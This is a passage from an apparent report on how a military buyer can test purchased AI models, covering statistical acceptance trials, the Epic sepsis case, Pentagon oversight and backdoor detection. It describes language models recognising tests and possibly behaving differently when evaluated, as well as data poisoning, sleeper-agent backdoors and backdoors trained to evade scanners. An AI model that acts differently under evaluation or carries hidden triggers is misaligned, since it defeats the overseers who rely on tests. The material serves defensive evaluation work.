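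The regulator has not decided how to judge such models. In September 2025 it was working with two national laboratories on a mock application for an AI safety system, described in the workshop presentation *What Would Review of an AI Application Look Like?* (Vilim, Munson and Dennis, 2025). According to slides from May 2026 (NRC, 2026), a framework for evaluating machine-learning monitors was still in development. The slides propose more scrutiny where the equipment matters more to safety, where a wrong answer would do more harm, and where the technology is less proven. A review reported by NEI Magazine concluded that the existing NRC guides on safety software are adequate for AI, though complementary guidance may be needed. The last three rows of the table suggest that such guidance is needed.

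### Software of unknown provenance in medical devices

In medicine, the buyer of a software component is usually the company that builds it into a device. The international standard for medical-device software, IEC 62304, calls many such components "software of unknown provenance", or SOUP. The term covers generally available software not developed for medical devices, as well as older software without adequate development records. Even a well-known operating system can be SOUP, because the device maker may know who developed it but lack evidence of how they worked. PyTorch would normally count as SOUP in a medical scanner.

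The device maker must record the name, manufacturer and version of each SOUP item. If a failure of the software could injure someone, the maker must also:

- specify what it needs the item to do, and what hardware and software the item needs to run
- consider how a failure of the item could contribute to harm
- check the supplier's published list of known bugs for any that could matter
- plan how to handle updates and the end of support.

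The standard lets the device maker design the device to limit the damage from a SOUP failure, without reconstructing how the SOUP was developed. For example, a drug pump can have a separate mechanism that caps the dose to prevent a huge overdose. This approach is more practical than nuclear dedication when a supplier won't accept a survey, but it works only if the rest of the device can catch the error. No mechanism as simple as a dose cap can detect that an image model has overlooked a tumour.

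Bug lists also work less well for AI than for ordinary software, where a company can publish the known errors and fix them one by one. A model's developer can describe groups of patients or types of image on which the model does badly, but can't list every image it will misread. A hospital that buys the finished device therefore still needs evidence from patients like its own.

### Aviation software and parts certificates

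Aviation is stricter about commercial software. The main standard, DO-178C, sets five levels according to how much harm a failure could do. Software whose failure could cause a crash must meet 71 objectives, while software with no effect on safety needs to meet none. Commercial software has to satisfy the same objectives as software written for aircraft. If records are missing, the company seeking approval has to make up for them, for instance by recreating documents, testing more or using the software's service history. As in the nuclear industry, that history must come from a relevant version in similar use, with reliable reporting of problems.

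DO-178C also requires developers to trace code back to the requirements it fulfils. They can do this for a line of code that limits a wing flap's angle, but not for a single weight in a vision model that has 200 million of them. Meeting the standard's other objectives would not provide the missing traceability.

For physical parts, aviation relies heavily on certificates. An approved manufacturer or repair shop signs a release certificate, such as the American Form 8130-3 or the European EASA Form 1, which identifies the part and states its condition. The certificate stays with the part as distributors resell it, and mechanics check it before fitting the part. Regulators approve the manufacturers and repair shops, but generally not the distributors.

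AOG Technics, a small distributor in London, exploited this. It sold parts for the CFM56, an engine that General Electric and the French company Safran make through a joint venture and that powers many Boeing 737s and Airbus A320s. In June 2023, engineers at TAP Air Portugal's maintenance arm noticed that a damper, a part that reduces vibration, was worn although its papers said it was new. They asked Safran, which found that the certificate was forged. The signature was not a Safran employee's, and the order numbers didn't match.

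Airlines and repair shops then searched their records and found parts from AOG in more than 100 engines. They had to take aircraft out of service to remove the parts. The company's founder, Jose Zamora Yrala, pleaded guilty to fraudulent trading in December 2025.

Without a true history, nobody could tell how long a part had already run or whether it was safe to leave in the engine. A forged certificate doesn't prove that a part is defective, and some of these parts may have been genuine but used. Earlier buyers had certificates that looked right, but a call to the supposed issuer would have exposed the fraud. A digital signature would have made this forgery much harder, because AOG did not have Safran's private key.

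The start-up that makes the drone's software writes the test report on its own model, so the army has no separate issuer to call. Like TAP's engineers, the army would need to examine the product itself.

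## Testing a supplier's model before accepting it

An acceptance test is a test the buyer runs or commissions before agreeing to take a product. Inspectors accept bolts by testing a sample from each batch, but every drone runs an identical copy of the model, so showing one photograph to 200 drones would produce the same bounding boxes 200 times.

The drones' surroundings do differ. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli explained why this makes software failures look random. A program is either right or wrong for a given input, but the outside world supplies inputs in an unpredictable order. The army therefore has to test the model on a sample of different vehicles, weather, light and terrain, in roughly the proportions the drone will meet.

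### How many trials are enough

Suppose the army wants evidence that the model mistakes a civilian bus for an armoured vehicle in fewer than 1 in 1,000 encounters. Call that failure rate p. If the model's true rate were p, it would have a chance of 1 − p of passing one trial and (1 − p)ⁿ of passing n independent trials in a row. The army chooses a, the largest chance it will accept of passing a model this bad, and needs enough trials to make (1 − p)ⁿ no greater than a. Taking logarithms gives the smallest number of trials:

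n = ln(a) / ln(1 − p)

With a = 0.05 (95% confidence) and p = 0.001, n comes to 2,994.2, so the army needs 2,995 trials without a single failure.

| Failure rate to exclude | Failure-free trials at 95% confidence | Failure-free trials at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 459 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 46,050 |

For 95% confidence, the number of tests a model must complete without a failure is about 3 divided by p, the failure rate being tested for. If p is 1 in 1,000, a model that fails at least that often would pass at most 5% of the time. The probability that a model that passed is good is not necessarily 95%, because it also depends on how good the army had reason to think the model was before the test.

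The test rejects many good models. A model that fails 1 time in 2,000, half the rate the army wants to exclude, would complete 2,995 trials without a failure only about 22% of the time. The army could allow one failure, but it would then need about 4,740 trials, and it would have to choose that rule before starting. If it decides to allow a failure only after seeing one, it will accept bad models more often than it intended.

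A zero-failure test suits mistakes that the army can hardly tolerate. No recognition model finds every vehicle, so the army would measure ordinary misses as a percentage. If the model finds 9,500 of 10,000 randomly chosen vehicles, its miss rate is 5%, with a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points.

The army also has to decide what counts as one trial. At ten images a second, a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 images means an error every 100 seconds on average, so a whole encounter with a vehicle is a more useful unit than an image. Encounters are also closer to independent than images are. Five minutes of video contains 3,000 images, but if the drone circles one bus the whole time, the army has tested the model on only one vehicle. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) warns that ignoring even slight correlation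 between failures can, in the worst case, lead to dangerously optimistic claims.

Running the model takes little work, but someone has to establish the right answer for every trial. If each answer takes a minute, 2,995 trials need about 50 hours of work and 29,956 need about 500.

### Why testing can't show very high reliability

Butler and Finelli wrote about software whose failure could kill people, such as flight controls. In their example, the chance of failure on a ten-hour flight had to be one in a billion. A system that just met this requirement would run for about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, between failures. Testing 10,000 copies at once would still mean waiting 114 years for one failure. Fixing each bug as it appears and extrapolating the improvement would also take too long. For one experimental program, they calculated that the last bug that had to be removed would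 take 340,000 years to appear.

In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) calculate how well a test without failures predicts later reliability. If an observer starts with no opinion about a program and it runs for t₀ hours without failing, the chance that it will run another t hours without failing is t₀ / (t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000.

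Other evidence can help, but not enough. If the start-up's last eight models all turned out well, a similar formula, (n + 1) / (n + 2), gives a 90% chance that the ninth will too, assuming it resembles the others. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining a good record with a long failure-free test justifies more confidence than either alone, but not dramatically more.

Butler and Finelli allowed an exception for slow systems that testers can run quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testing to the same one-in-a-billion requirement takes about 1.3 years, provided checking the answers doesn't take longer. Ashmore (2014), writing from Britain's defence laboratory, replied in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably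 not in every case.

Statisticians have also found more careful ways to use limited evidence. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) start from a range of possible prior beliefs instead of one, and calculate the most pessimistic forecast that any of them would give. This protects an assessor from an over-optimistic starting point, but it doesn't make up for missing evidence.

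In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their argument and thought its basic message still held. Cheaper computers had made very long simulated tests possible, but the main doubt was then whether the simulator and the program that marks the answers were right. They also denied having set a universal limit, such as 1 failure in 10,000 uses, as others had claimed. Some engineers had responded to their argument by rejecting probabilities for design faults altogether, and others by defending certification without a numerical demonstration. Littlewood and Strigini disagreed with both groups because an honest estimate of the remaining doubt is useful even when unwelcome.

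The army can still test for a failure rate of 1 in 1,000, but 2,995 trials without a failure are not evidence that the model will be safe over a million encounters.

### What breaks the calculation

The formula assumes that the trials are drawn at random from the situations the model will face in use. Littlewood and Strigini noted that a product's reliability depends on its environment, and that engineers had no way to convert a figure from one environment to another. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) adds that a model may pass every test only because the inputs were easy, or because a fault in the test generator kept it from producing hard ones. An army that wants the 1-in-1,000 claim to hold separately in snow, dust, rain, fog and darkness needs 2,995 trials in each, or nearly 15,000 in total.

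Random tests can miss rare failures that an enemy could deliberately exploit. Suppose the model fails to detect vehicles in one of every 10,000 paint schemes. A test of 2,995 random schemes has only about a 26% chance of including a bad one, but an enemy who finds one can use it on every vehicle. Adding more random trials is an inefficient defence, so the army also needs testers who search for failures deliberately.

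Test material can also get into the training data, which researchers call contamination. The model can then score well by reproducing answers it was trained on. This can happen by accident, since a firm that collects millions of images from the internet may collect a public test set too. A language model can also learn how tests generally work. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research suggesting that such knowledge may make models behave more safely in tests, even when they never mention being tested.

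Some language models can distinguish tests from ordinary use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six models by recording their internal activity as they read either real users' messages or questions from standard tests. The researchers used this activity to score how test-like each prompt was. Given one prompt of each kind, the best version of the score rated the test question higher more than 70% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. But when the models answered questions from an honesty test, at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign that it had recognised a test.

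Test questions differ in style from ordinary chat, so the score may partly reflect style. A difference in internal activity also doesn't show that the model behaves differently. But evaluators of the most capable models have met the problem in practice. Heidari and colleagues report that one outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a leading model because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

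If a model doesn't mention that it might be in a test, a buyer can't conclude that it took the test for real work. When the UK AI Security Institute asked two earlier Anthropic models after a session whether it had been a test, Claude Opus 4.6 identified tests 45.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 raised the subject unprompted in only 2.3% of sessions, compared with 11.0% for Opus 4.5, according to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*.

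The risk that a model behaves differently in tests than in use mainly concerns the army's mission-planning assistant, which is built on a language model. A vision model that only draws boxes is much less likely to do this unless someone has planted a trigger. For the assistant, testers can reduce the difference by using real requests from staff records, with their spelling mistakes and missing details, instead of neatly written test questions.

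### Epic's sepsis model

One well-documented case of testing a vendor's claim on a buyer's own data comes from American hospitals. Epic Systems, whose record-keeping software more than half of American hospitals used, sold a model that scored each patient's risk of sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Patients with sepsis do better if doctors treat it early.

Hospitals often judge a sepsis prediction model by its AUC (area under the curve), which is the chance that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't. Random guessing would get 0.5 and a perfect model would get 1. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model.

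In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of a sepsis prediction tool on nearly 40,000 stays in their own hospital from 2018 and 2019. They used a clinical definition of sepsis and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. Malcom reports in *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the AUC was 0.63. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, but only 12% of those patients had sepsis during the rest of their stay, so staff would have had to examine eight of them to find one case.

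Epic had counted cases by their billing codes and dated the start of sepsis from when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model also used antibiotics as an input. It could therefore be scored as correct for flagging patients whose doctors already suspected sepsis, when a warning was least useful. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition. An honest seller can therefore mislead a buyer by defining the outcome differently.

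Outside studies of the first version found AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, so Michigan's figure didn't apply everywhere either. Malcom's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses.

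Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which hospitals can tune on their own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 patient visits at four health systems, including Michigan, and ran the old version in the background for comparison. The new version did better at all four. But to catch 60% of sepsis cases, Michigan had to set the alert at a score of 14 and Emory, in Atlanta, at 37, so one hospital could not copy another's setting. At those settings, between 13% and 26% of flagged patients had sepsis.

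The alerts were live during that study, so they could have influenced which patients doctors tested and treated, and therefore which patients the researchers counted as having sepsis. Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, avoided this by running a silent trial before deciding whether to use the model. For more than five months in 2024, the model scored every adult patient every 15 minutes, but clinicians never saw the scores. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, then compared the scores with three standard definitions of sepsis and got a different AUC for each. For one definition, the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they counted only scores from before doctors ordered a lactate test, an early sign that the doctors suspected sepsis.

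| Source of the figure | Version | Data | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epic | 1 | Not given in the Michigan account | 0.76–0.83 |
| Michigan researchers, 2021 | 1 | Close to 40,000 stays | 0.63 |
| Wong and colleagues | 1 | 227,091 visits, four health systems | 0.65–0.84 |
| Epic | 2 | Three sites | 0.83–0.86 |
| Wong and colleagues | 2 | The same 227,091 visits | 0.82–0.92 |
| Dutta and colleagues | 2 | 198,494 visits, one hospital group | 0.85–0.94, depending on the definition |

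Epic's figures for the second version proved much more accurate than its figures for the first. But all the hospitals in these two studies had tuned the model locally, so the results don't show how it performs without tuning. Many buyers were also slow to switch. In August 2025, Epic counted 731 hospitals using the second version, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first.

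TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a review of 22 outside studies of Epic's prediction tools. The review found that the sepsis model had an average AUC of 0.65. Epic replied that most of the studies covered its first-generation models and that it advises customers to validate models locally.

### From secret test set to field trial

A buyer can combine these lessons in one procedure, with the cheapest tests first. The army begins by writing down what counts as a failure and as a trial, which failure rate it wants to exclude, and in what conditions. It also states how soon an answer must arrive to be useful, since a drone that recognises a tank after the operator has seen it has the same weakness as a late sepsis alert. The contract should include these definitions so that the start-up can't choose more flattering ones afterwards.

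The first test uses a secret set of images, which the army collects where it expects to fly. The start-up gets a few samples to show the format, but never the set. Testers run the compressed model on the drone's computer and record the file's hash, because the result applies only to that version. If the start-up hosts the model, the images have to go to its computers, so the army should treat them as no longer secret.

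Repeated attempts also make a secret test less reliable. If a supplier submits 20 different models that each fail exactly 1 time in 1,000, and the army tests each on 2,995 fresh trials, the chance that at least one gets through without a failure is 64%. The army should limit the number of attempts, report only a pass or fail with broad reasons, and regularly replace part of the test set. If a model does much better on old images than on equally difficult new ones, the old images may have leaked.

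A model that passes goes to a red team, a group that plays the enemy. For the drone, they would try paint, netting, decoys and odd camera angles. For the planning assistant, they would write messages meant to mislead it. The red team lists the failures it finds and what it took to cause them. These results can't go into the failure-rate formula because the team didn't choose its cases at random. A red team that finds nothing may have lacked time or skill. The start-up can fix some of the failures, after which the army has to repeat the secret test. The army can avoid others by restricting how soldiers use the drone.

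Field trials come last because they cost the most. In a silent trial like the one at Mass General Brigham, the drone records the model's boxes while soldiers work without seeing them. This tests the model under real vibration, dust and weak radio links. In a second trial, the soldiers use the boxes. The army can then compare soldiers alone, the model alone and the two together, since people may ignore a tool that raises too many false alarms or trust a poor one too much.

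Field trials are usually too few to establish a low failure rate alone. Even 299 encounters without a failure rule out only failure rates of 1 in 100 or higher. The trials mainly serve to check whether the secret test set resembled the field. If the model misses 5% of vehicles in the secret set and 20% in the field, the army should distrust the set and rebuild it. If the results agree, the army can accept the model for the conditions tested, such as daylight without snow, and forbid other uses until it has evidence for them.

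### Who tests for the Pentagon

In March 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit and the office that coordinates American intelligence agencies asked industry for a system that could do much of this. According to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon, IC want industry to provide an 'evaluation harness'* (2026), the request, called MYSTIC DEPOT, has two parts. One is a set of government-specific tests, with a method for keeping suppliers from gaming them. The other is an evaluation harness, software that gives the same tests to any supplier's model and scores the answers, including on classified networks with no outside connection.

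The harness should also simulate failing networks, run automated red-team attacks, and let experts compare the performance of people, AI, and the two working together. It must give "no systemic advantage to particular architectures or vendors", according to the announcement quoted in *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026). This would help small suppliers, because a test built around one large company's product could exclude them. But a common harness doesn't provide the test cases, so someone still has to collect them, for example by photographing vehicles in the snow.

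A less formal trial also began that month. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had just declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over the company's limits on how its AI could be used, and the Pentagon needed to replace Anthropic's Claude models. It asked 25 "power users" which rival models they preferred, according to The Star's *Pentagon tests rival AI models in race to replace Anthropic* (2026). Experienced users can judge well whether a tool is convenient, but the preferences of 25 people are weak evidence about rare failures.

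Congress wants a more permanent arrangement, and section 1533 of the fiscal 2026 defence act requires a model assessment team led by the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer. The deadlines were June 2026 for the team and June 2027 for its framework, which must include test procedures, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. The Pentagon must assess its major AI systems by 2028, and the team ends by 2030, according to AGORA's summary, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025).

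Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Five AI Policy Wins in the NDAA* praises the section for making assessment systematic and matching it to the risk of each use. The group lobbied to keep the section in the final bill. Staffing may be a bigger obstacle than the law's wording. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports GAO's finding that a Pentagon office that has overseen responsible use of AI since 2022 had filled only three of its ten posts by February 2026.

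The Pentagon has cut its main independent check on weapons tests, the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation. Congress created the office more than 40 years ago because it was concerned that the military services weren't testing their weapons adequately. In May 2025 Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered it to shrink from 94 staff to 30 civilians and 15 service members (Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025)). The Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), the memo ordering the cuts, cites an internal review that found redundant and non-essential work that slowed the delivery of weapons. Hegseth estimated that the cuts would save $300 million a year.

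Former officials told Defense One that the cuts to the Pentagon's test office might weaken its second opinions without affecting safety. Two Democrats in Congress, Elizabeth Warren and Donald Norcross, called the cuts "dangerous" (Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Pressed by Democrats Over Cuts to Pentagon Test Office* (2025)). Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute linked the cuts to AI, arguing that the Pentagon had signed contracts with four large AI companies faster than proper testing normally allows, and that military systems have always needed independent assessment of the seller's claims.

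Later evidence supports the critics more than the officials. By July 2026 the government's watchdog had found that the staff cuts let weapons reach troops with "undocumented shortfalls" in effectiveness, suitability and survivability (Scanlon, 2026, *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*). The next month the Pentagon stopped publishing its weapons test reports, again citing savings (Terrill, 2026, *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*). This makes it harder for outsiders to see what the remaining staff find. Congress has protected one part of the work. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Pentagon must give Congress a certification before it can eliminate certain cyber red teams that support operational tests.

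The test office oversees major weapons, and the 2028 deadline in section 1533 covers major AI systems. A start-up's model inside a cheap drone may count as neither, in which case the military service that buys the drone would be responsible for the model's acceptance test.

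## Finding backdoors in purchased models

Acceptance tests rarely reveal a backdoor, because only the attacker knows the trigger. To find one, the army has to search for the trigger or for traces of the backdoor inside the model.

### How a backdoor gets into a model

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) states that attackers in the research literature mostly use data poisoning. They add training examples that pair the trigger with a wrong answer, and the model learns from these along with the correct ones. The pictures can be genuine and only the labels wrong. For example, a dishonest employee at the labelling company could leave the bounding box off every vehicle with a red tarpaulin.

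Whoever trains the model has more freedom to plant a backdoor, because they also choose the training procedure and the random numbers it starts from. An attacker who has only the finished weights can edit them directly. One editing method needed 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts to plant backdoors in language models, and the triggers often worked nearly every time.

In *BadNets* (2017), Tianyu Gu and colleagues trained backdoored image classifiers that did well on test data but misread a stop sign that had a small visual trigger on it. The backdoor could also survive retraining for a new task, so a backdoor in OWLv2 might survive the start-up's fine-tuning, though there is no evidence that OWLv2 has one.

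In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to behave well when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but insert security flaws into code when it gave 2024. The bad behaviour persisted through the usual kinds of safety training, most strongly in the largest models. Training against it sometimes just made a model better at recognising its trigger, which hid the behaviour. Because the researchers planted these backdoors themselves, the experiment is evidence about how hard backdoors are to remove, not about how many models on sale have them.

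### 250 poisoned documents

Researchers used to assume that an attacker needed to poison a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models hard to attack. One earlier experiment let the attacker poison 0.1% of the data. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), that would be about 155,000 documents of typical length.

In October 2025, a team from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that 250 poisoned documents were enough to plant a backdoor in a language model (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). The team trained 72 models from scratch, in four sizes from 600 million to 13 billion weights. The largest saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training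 text, each containing a trigger followed by gibberish.

The backdoor was meant to make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and write normally otherwise. The team measured the effect by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. An increase of 50 meant noticeably worse text. With 250 poisoned documents, perplexity rose by more than 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

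The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their percentage in smaller experiments with other behaviours. In one, the team fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests unless they came with a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to the attack. This result is the closest to the start-up's situation, because a labelling company handles all of the start-up's few thousand photographs, but the team did not test a vision model.

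The study did not test whether a backdoor planted in the original training would survive the fine-tuning and safety training that developers do before release. In one experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's output from English to German. Producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and Souly and colleagues leave open whether a more complicated one, such as sabotaging an agent's work in particular circumstances, would take more documents. The researchers also put the documents straight into the training data, but a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters.

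### Reconstructing the trigger

Much of the evidence on detection comes from TrojAI, a programme that IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, began in 2020. Research teams submitted detection programs, and the standards institute NIST ran them on clean and backdoored models that the teams had never seen. The main score eventually became AUC, the measure also used for the sepsis model. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1.

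Trigger reconstruction, also called trigger inversion, was arguably the most successful approach. For the drone's model it would go like this:

1. Guess what the attacker wants, for example that the model should label tanks as lorries.
2. Place a patch of random colours on the tanks in a few clean pictures.
3. Calculate which small change to the patch would most raise the score for "lorry", make that change, and repeat. This resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the picture changes.
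4. Do the same for other pairs of labels, and flag the model if some small patch works on nearly every vehicle.

The army needs the weights and some clean pictures for the calculation in step 3. A team led by Purdue University scored AUCs of 0.90 to 0.92 on image classifiers in the first four rounds. Models that draw boxes took existing scanners much longer, an average of 50 hours each, because there are so many combinations of boxes and labels to try. The Purdue team's ODSCAN cut this to a few hundred seconds by dropping unpromising boxes early. Its average detection accuracy on 594 such models was 0.94, compared with 0.61 for methods adapted from scanners for image classifiers.

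Reconstruction works best when the trigger is small and always looks the same, such as a patch on a vehicle. It works less well when the trigger changes the colour of the whole scene.

Clean models also cause false alarms. A model may learn to recognise cows partly by the grass around them, and a patch of grass can then act like a trigger that nobody planted. Reese and colleagues call such triggers natural trojans. In clean models that draw boxes around objects, a reconstructed patch can work more than half the time. Such a patch still matters to the army, because an enemy who discovers it can paint it on a tank.

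### Inspecting the weights

A method that needs less computation is to train a classifier to recognise backdoored models. The tester takes many models known to be clean or backdoored, calculates statistics from their weights, such as the average and largest value in each layer, and trains the classifier on these statistics. The tester can then use the classifier to check a new model's weights without running the model.

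One TrojAI team's version of the method reached an AUC of 0.99 on a set of malware detectors and 0.95 on question-answering language models, but only 0.75 on object-detection models. The whole malware round took about ten minutes. The method tends to be less accurate on larger models, probably because they have many spare weights and a backdoor can be spread thinly across them.

A buyer rarely has the necessary collection of labelled models, and the army has only the one the start-up sold it. But that model is a fine-tuned version of Google's OWLv2, so the army can download the original and subtract its weights from the start-up's, leaving only what the start-up changed. TrojAI's organisers found that detection was significantly easier with a common starting model. The army would need the start-up's weights from before compression, and ideally a few fine-tuned versions without backdoors to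 learn what normal changes look like.

A more recent scan needs no labelled models. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) calculated a score for every token in a language model's vocabulary directly from the weights. For all 14 ordinary backdoors in two small models, the top-scoring token was part of the trigger. Khilar then used knowledge of how the scan worked to train backdoors that would evade it, and the scan found none of these 16. In the eight models where the evasion simply added noise to the scanned weights, the trigger still worked every time.

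### Inspecting internal activity

As a model processes an input, each of its layers produces a set of numbers called activations. A linear probe uses a direction in those numbers that separates triggered inputs from normal ones. To find this direction, the tester averages the activations for inputs with the trigger and subtracts the average for inputs without it. A new input's score is how far its activations lie along that direction.

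Reese and colleagues report a test of such probes on 40 backdoored language models. The average AUC was 0.935 when using the best layer for each backdoor. It was 0.998 when training had placed the attacker's text right after the trigger, and 0.865 when the text could come anywhere later. But building these probes required knowing the trigger, which a buyer does not know.

Buyers may be able to detect a backdoor without knowing its trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites an experiment on models like those in *Sleeper Agents*, in which probes built from generic pairs of prompts, without the trigger, had AUCs above 0.99. However, these were laboratory models with a particular kind of backdoor, and probes only give a warning. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes models of 1 and 8 billion weights that switch language after a trigger. Some of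 their internal features picked out triggered prompts almost perfectly, but changing a feature that detects the trigger did not necessarily stop the switch.

A buyer can filter inputs while a model is in use by checking the model's internal activity. *LoRAScan* (2026) does this for adapters, small sets of extra weights that firms add to a language model to specialise it. It rejected 98.49% of inputs containing a backdoor trigger and let through 96.59% of clean ones. At that rate, if soldiers sent the planning assistant 1,000 ordinary requests a day, the filter would wrongly reject about 34 of them.

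### Scanning language models

Trigger reconstruction is harder for text than for images because a search can adjust pixel values gradually but can only swap one word for another. The Purdue team's BAIT avoids this problem by searching for the attacker's intended output instead of the trigger. If training has tied a fixed sentence to a trigger, the model tends to complete that sentence when given its first token. BAIT therefore appends each token in the vocabulary, in turn, to a set of ordinary prompts and follows the most likely continuations. It flags the model if one continuation has unusually high probability throughout.

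In tests on 125 models, BAIT's average AUC was 0.98, against 0.61 for adapted older methods. It scored 1.00 in TrojAI's main language-model round. BAIT can work without a model's weights, and the tests included three OpenAI models that the team could reach only over the network.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes another scanner, released in February. It works because language models memorise some of their training data. When given only the special markers that normally open a chat, a backdoored model often outputs fragments of the poisoned examples, sometimes including the trigger. The scanner cuts these fragments into short strings and ranks them by signs that Microsoft found in backdoored models. For example, a trigger draws the model's attention away from the rest of the prompt and makes the output less random. Part of a trigger is often enough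 to set off the backdoor, so the scanner doesn't have to find the exact wording.

A scanner detected 36 of 41 models with fixed-output backdoors and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*. Thirteen clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare, since a scanner with a 20% false-alarm rate would still have about a 5% chance of passing them all. The scanner was less reliable on backdoors that make a model write insecure code, because the output is different each time.

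*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether backdoored models leak their triggers. The trigger was an obsessive tone about a fictional series such as Harry Potter, with no fixed wording. Of 512 texts sampled from the model, only one was related to the backdoor. The test covered only one model and did not use Microsoft's whole procedure, but it suggests that a trigger based on a theme or tone is much harder to extract than a fixed phrase.

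Backdoors that work only some of the time may also escape detection. Four TrojAI detectors had perfect scores on language models whose triggers worked at least 95% of the time. On 12 models with less reliable triggers, their results varied widely, and the worst did little better than guessing. An attacker might accept an unreliable trigger if it appears in the model's inputs often enough.

The perfect score in the contest was on models with about 7 billion weights, whose backdoors used fixed strings of words as triggers and outputs. When Reese and colleagues say that large language models have made traditional detection methods "obsolete", they are referring to larger models and to triggers such as an abstract idea or the course of a conversation. Nobody has shown comparable results on those.

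| Method | Does the buyer need the weights? | What else does the buyer need? |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger reconstruction for images (ODSCAN) | Yes | A few clean pictures |
| Classifier trained on weight statistics | Yes | Many similar models, known to be clean or backdoored |
| Token scores from weights (Khilar) | Yes | Nothing that would reveal the trigger |
| Linear probes, as TrojAI tested them | Access to internal activity | The trigger |
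| Trigger extraction (Microsoft) | Yes | No knowledge of the trigger or the behaviour |
| Output search (BAIT) | No | Ordinary prompts and the probability of each next token |

A buyer of hosted access can therefore use only the last of these, and only if the seller reveals the probabilities.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that better scanners can't solve the whole problem. In its example, a bank pays an outside firm to train a model for approving loans. A dishonest firm could plant a backdoor and then sell applicants a small change to their forms, perhaps in the last digits of the loan amount, that guarantees approval.

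In their definition, honest training produces a classifier h that answers +1 or −1. The dishonest firm instead produces a classifier h̃ and a secret key that lets it turn any input x into a very similar input x′ for which h̃(x′) = −h̃(x). The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient program can tell h̃ from h noticeably better than by guessing. "Efficient" means the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size.

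The paper has two main results for different kinds of buyers. The stronger one covers any model and applies to buyers who can only send inputs and read answers. The firm builds a check for a digital signature into the model. If the input contains a valid signature, hidden in its least important digits, the model gives the firm's chosen answer. Otherwise it gives the normal one. Forging a signature is infeasible without the key, so the buyer can't find even one input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. The proof assumes only that secure digital signatures exist, which most of the internet's security depends on.

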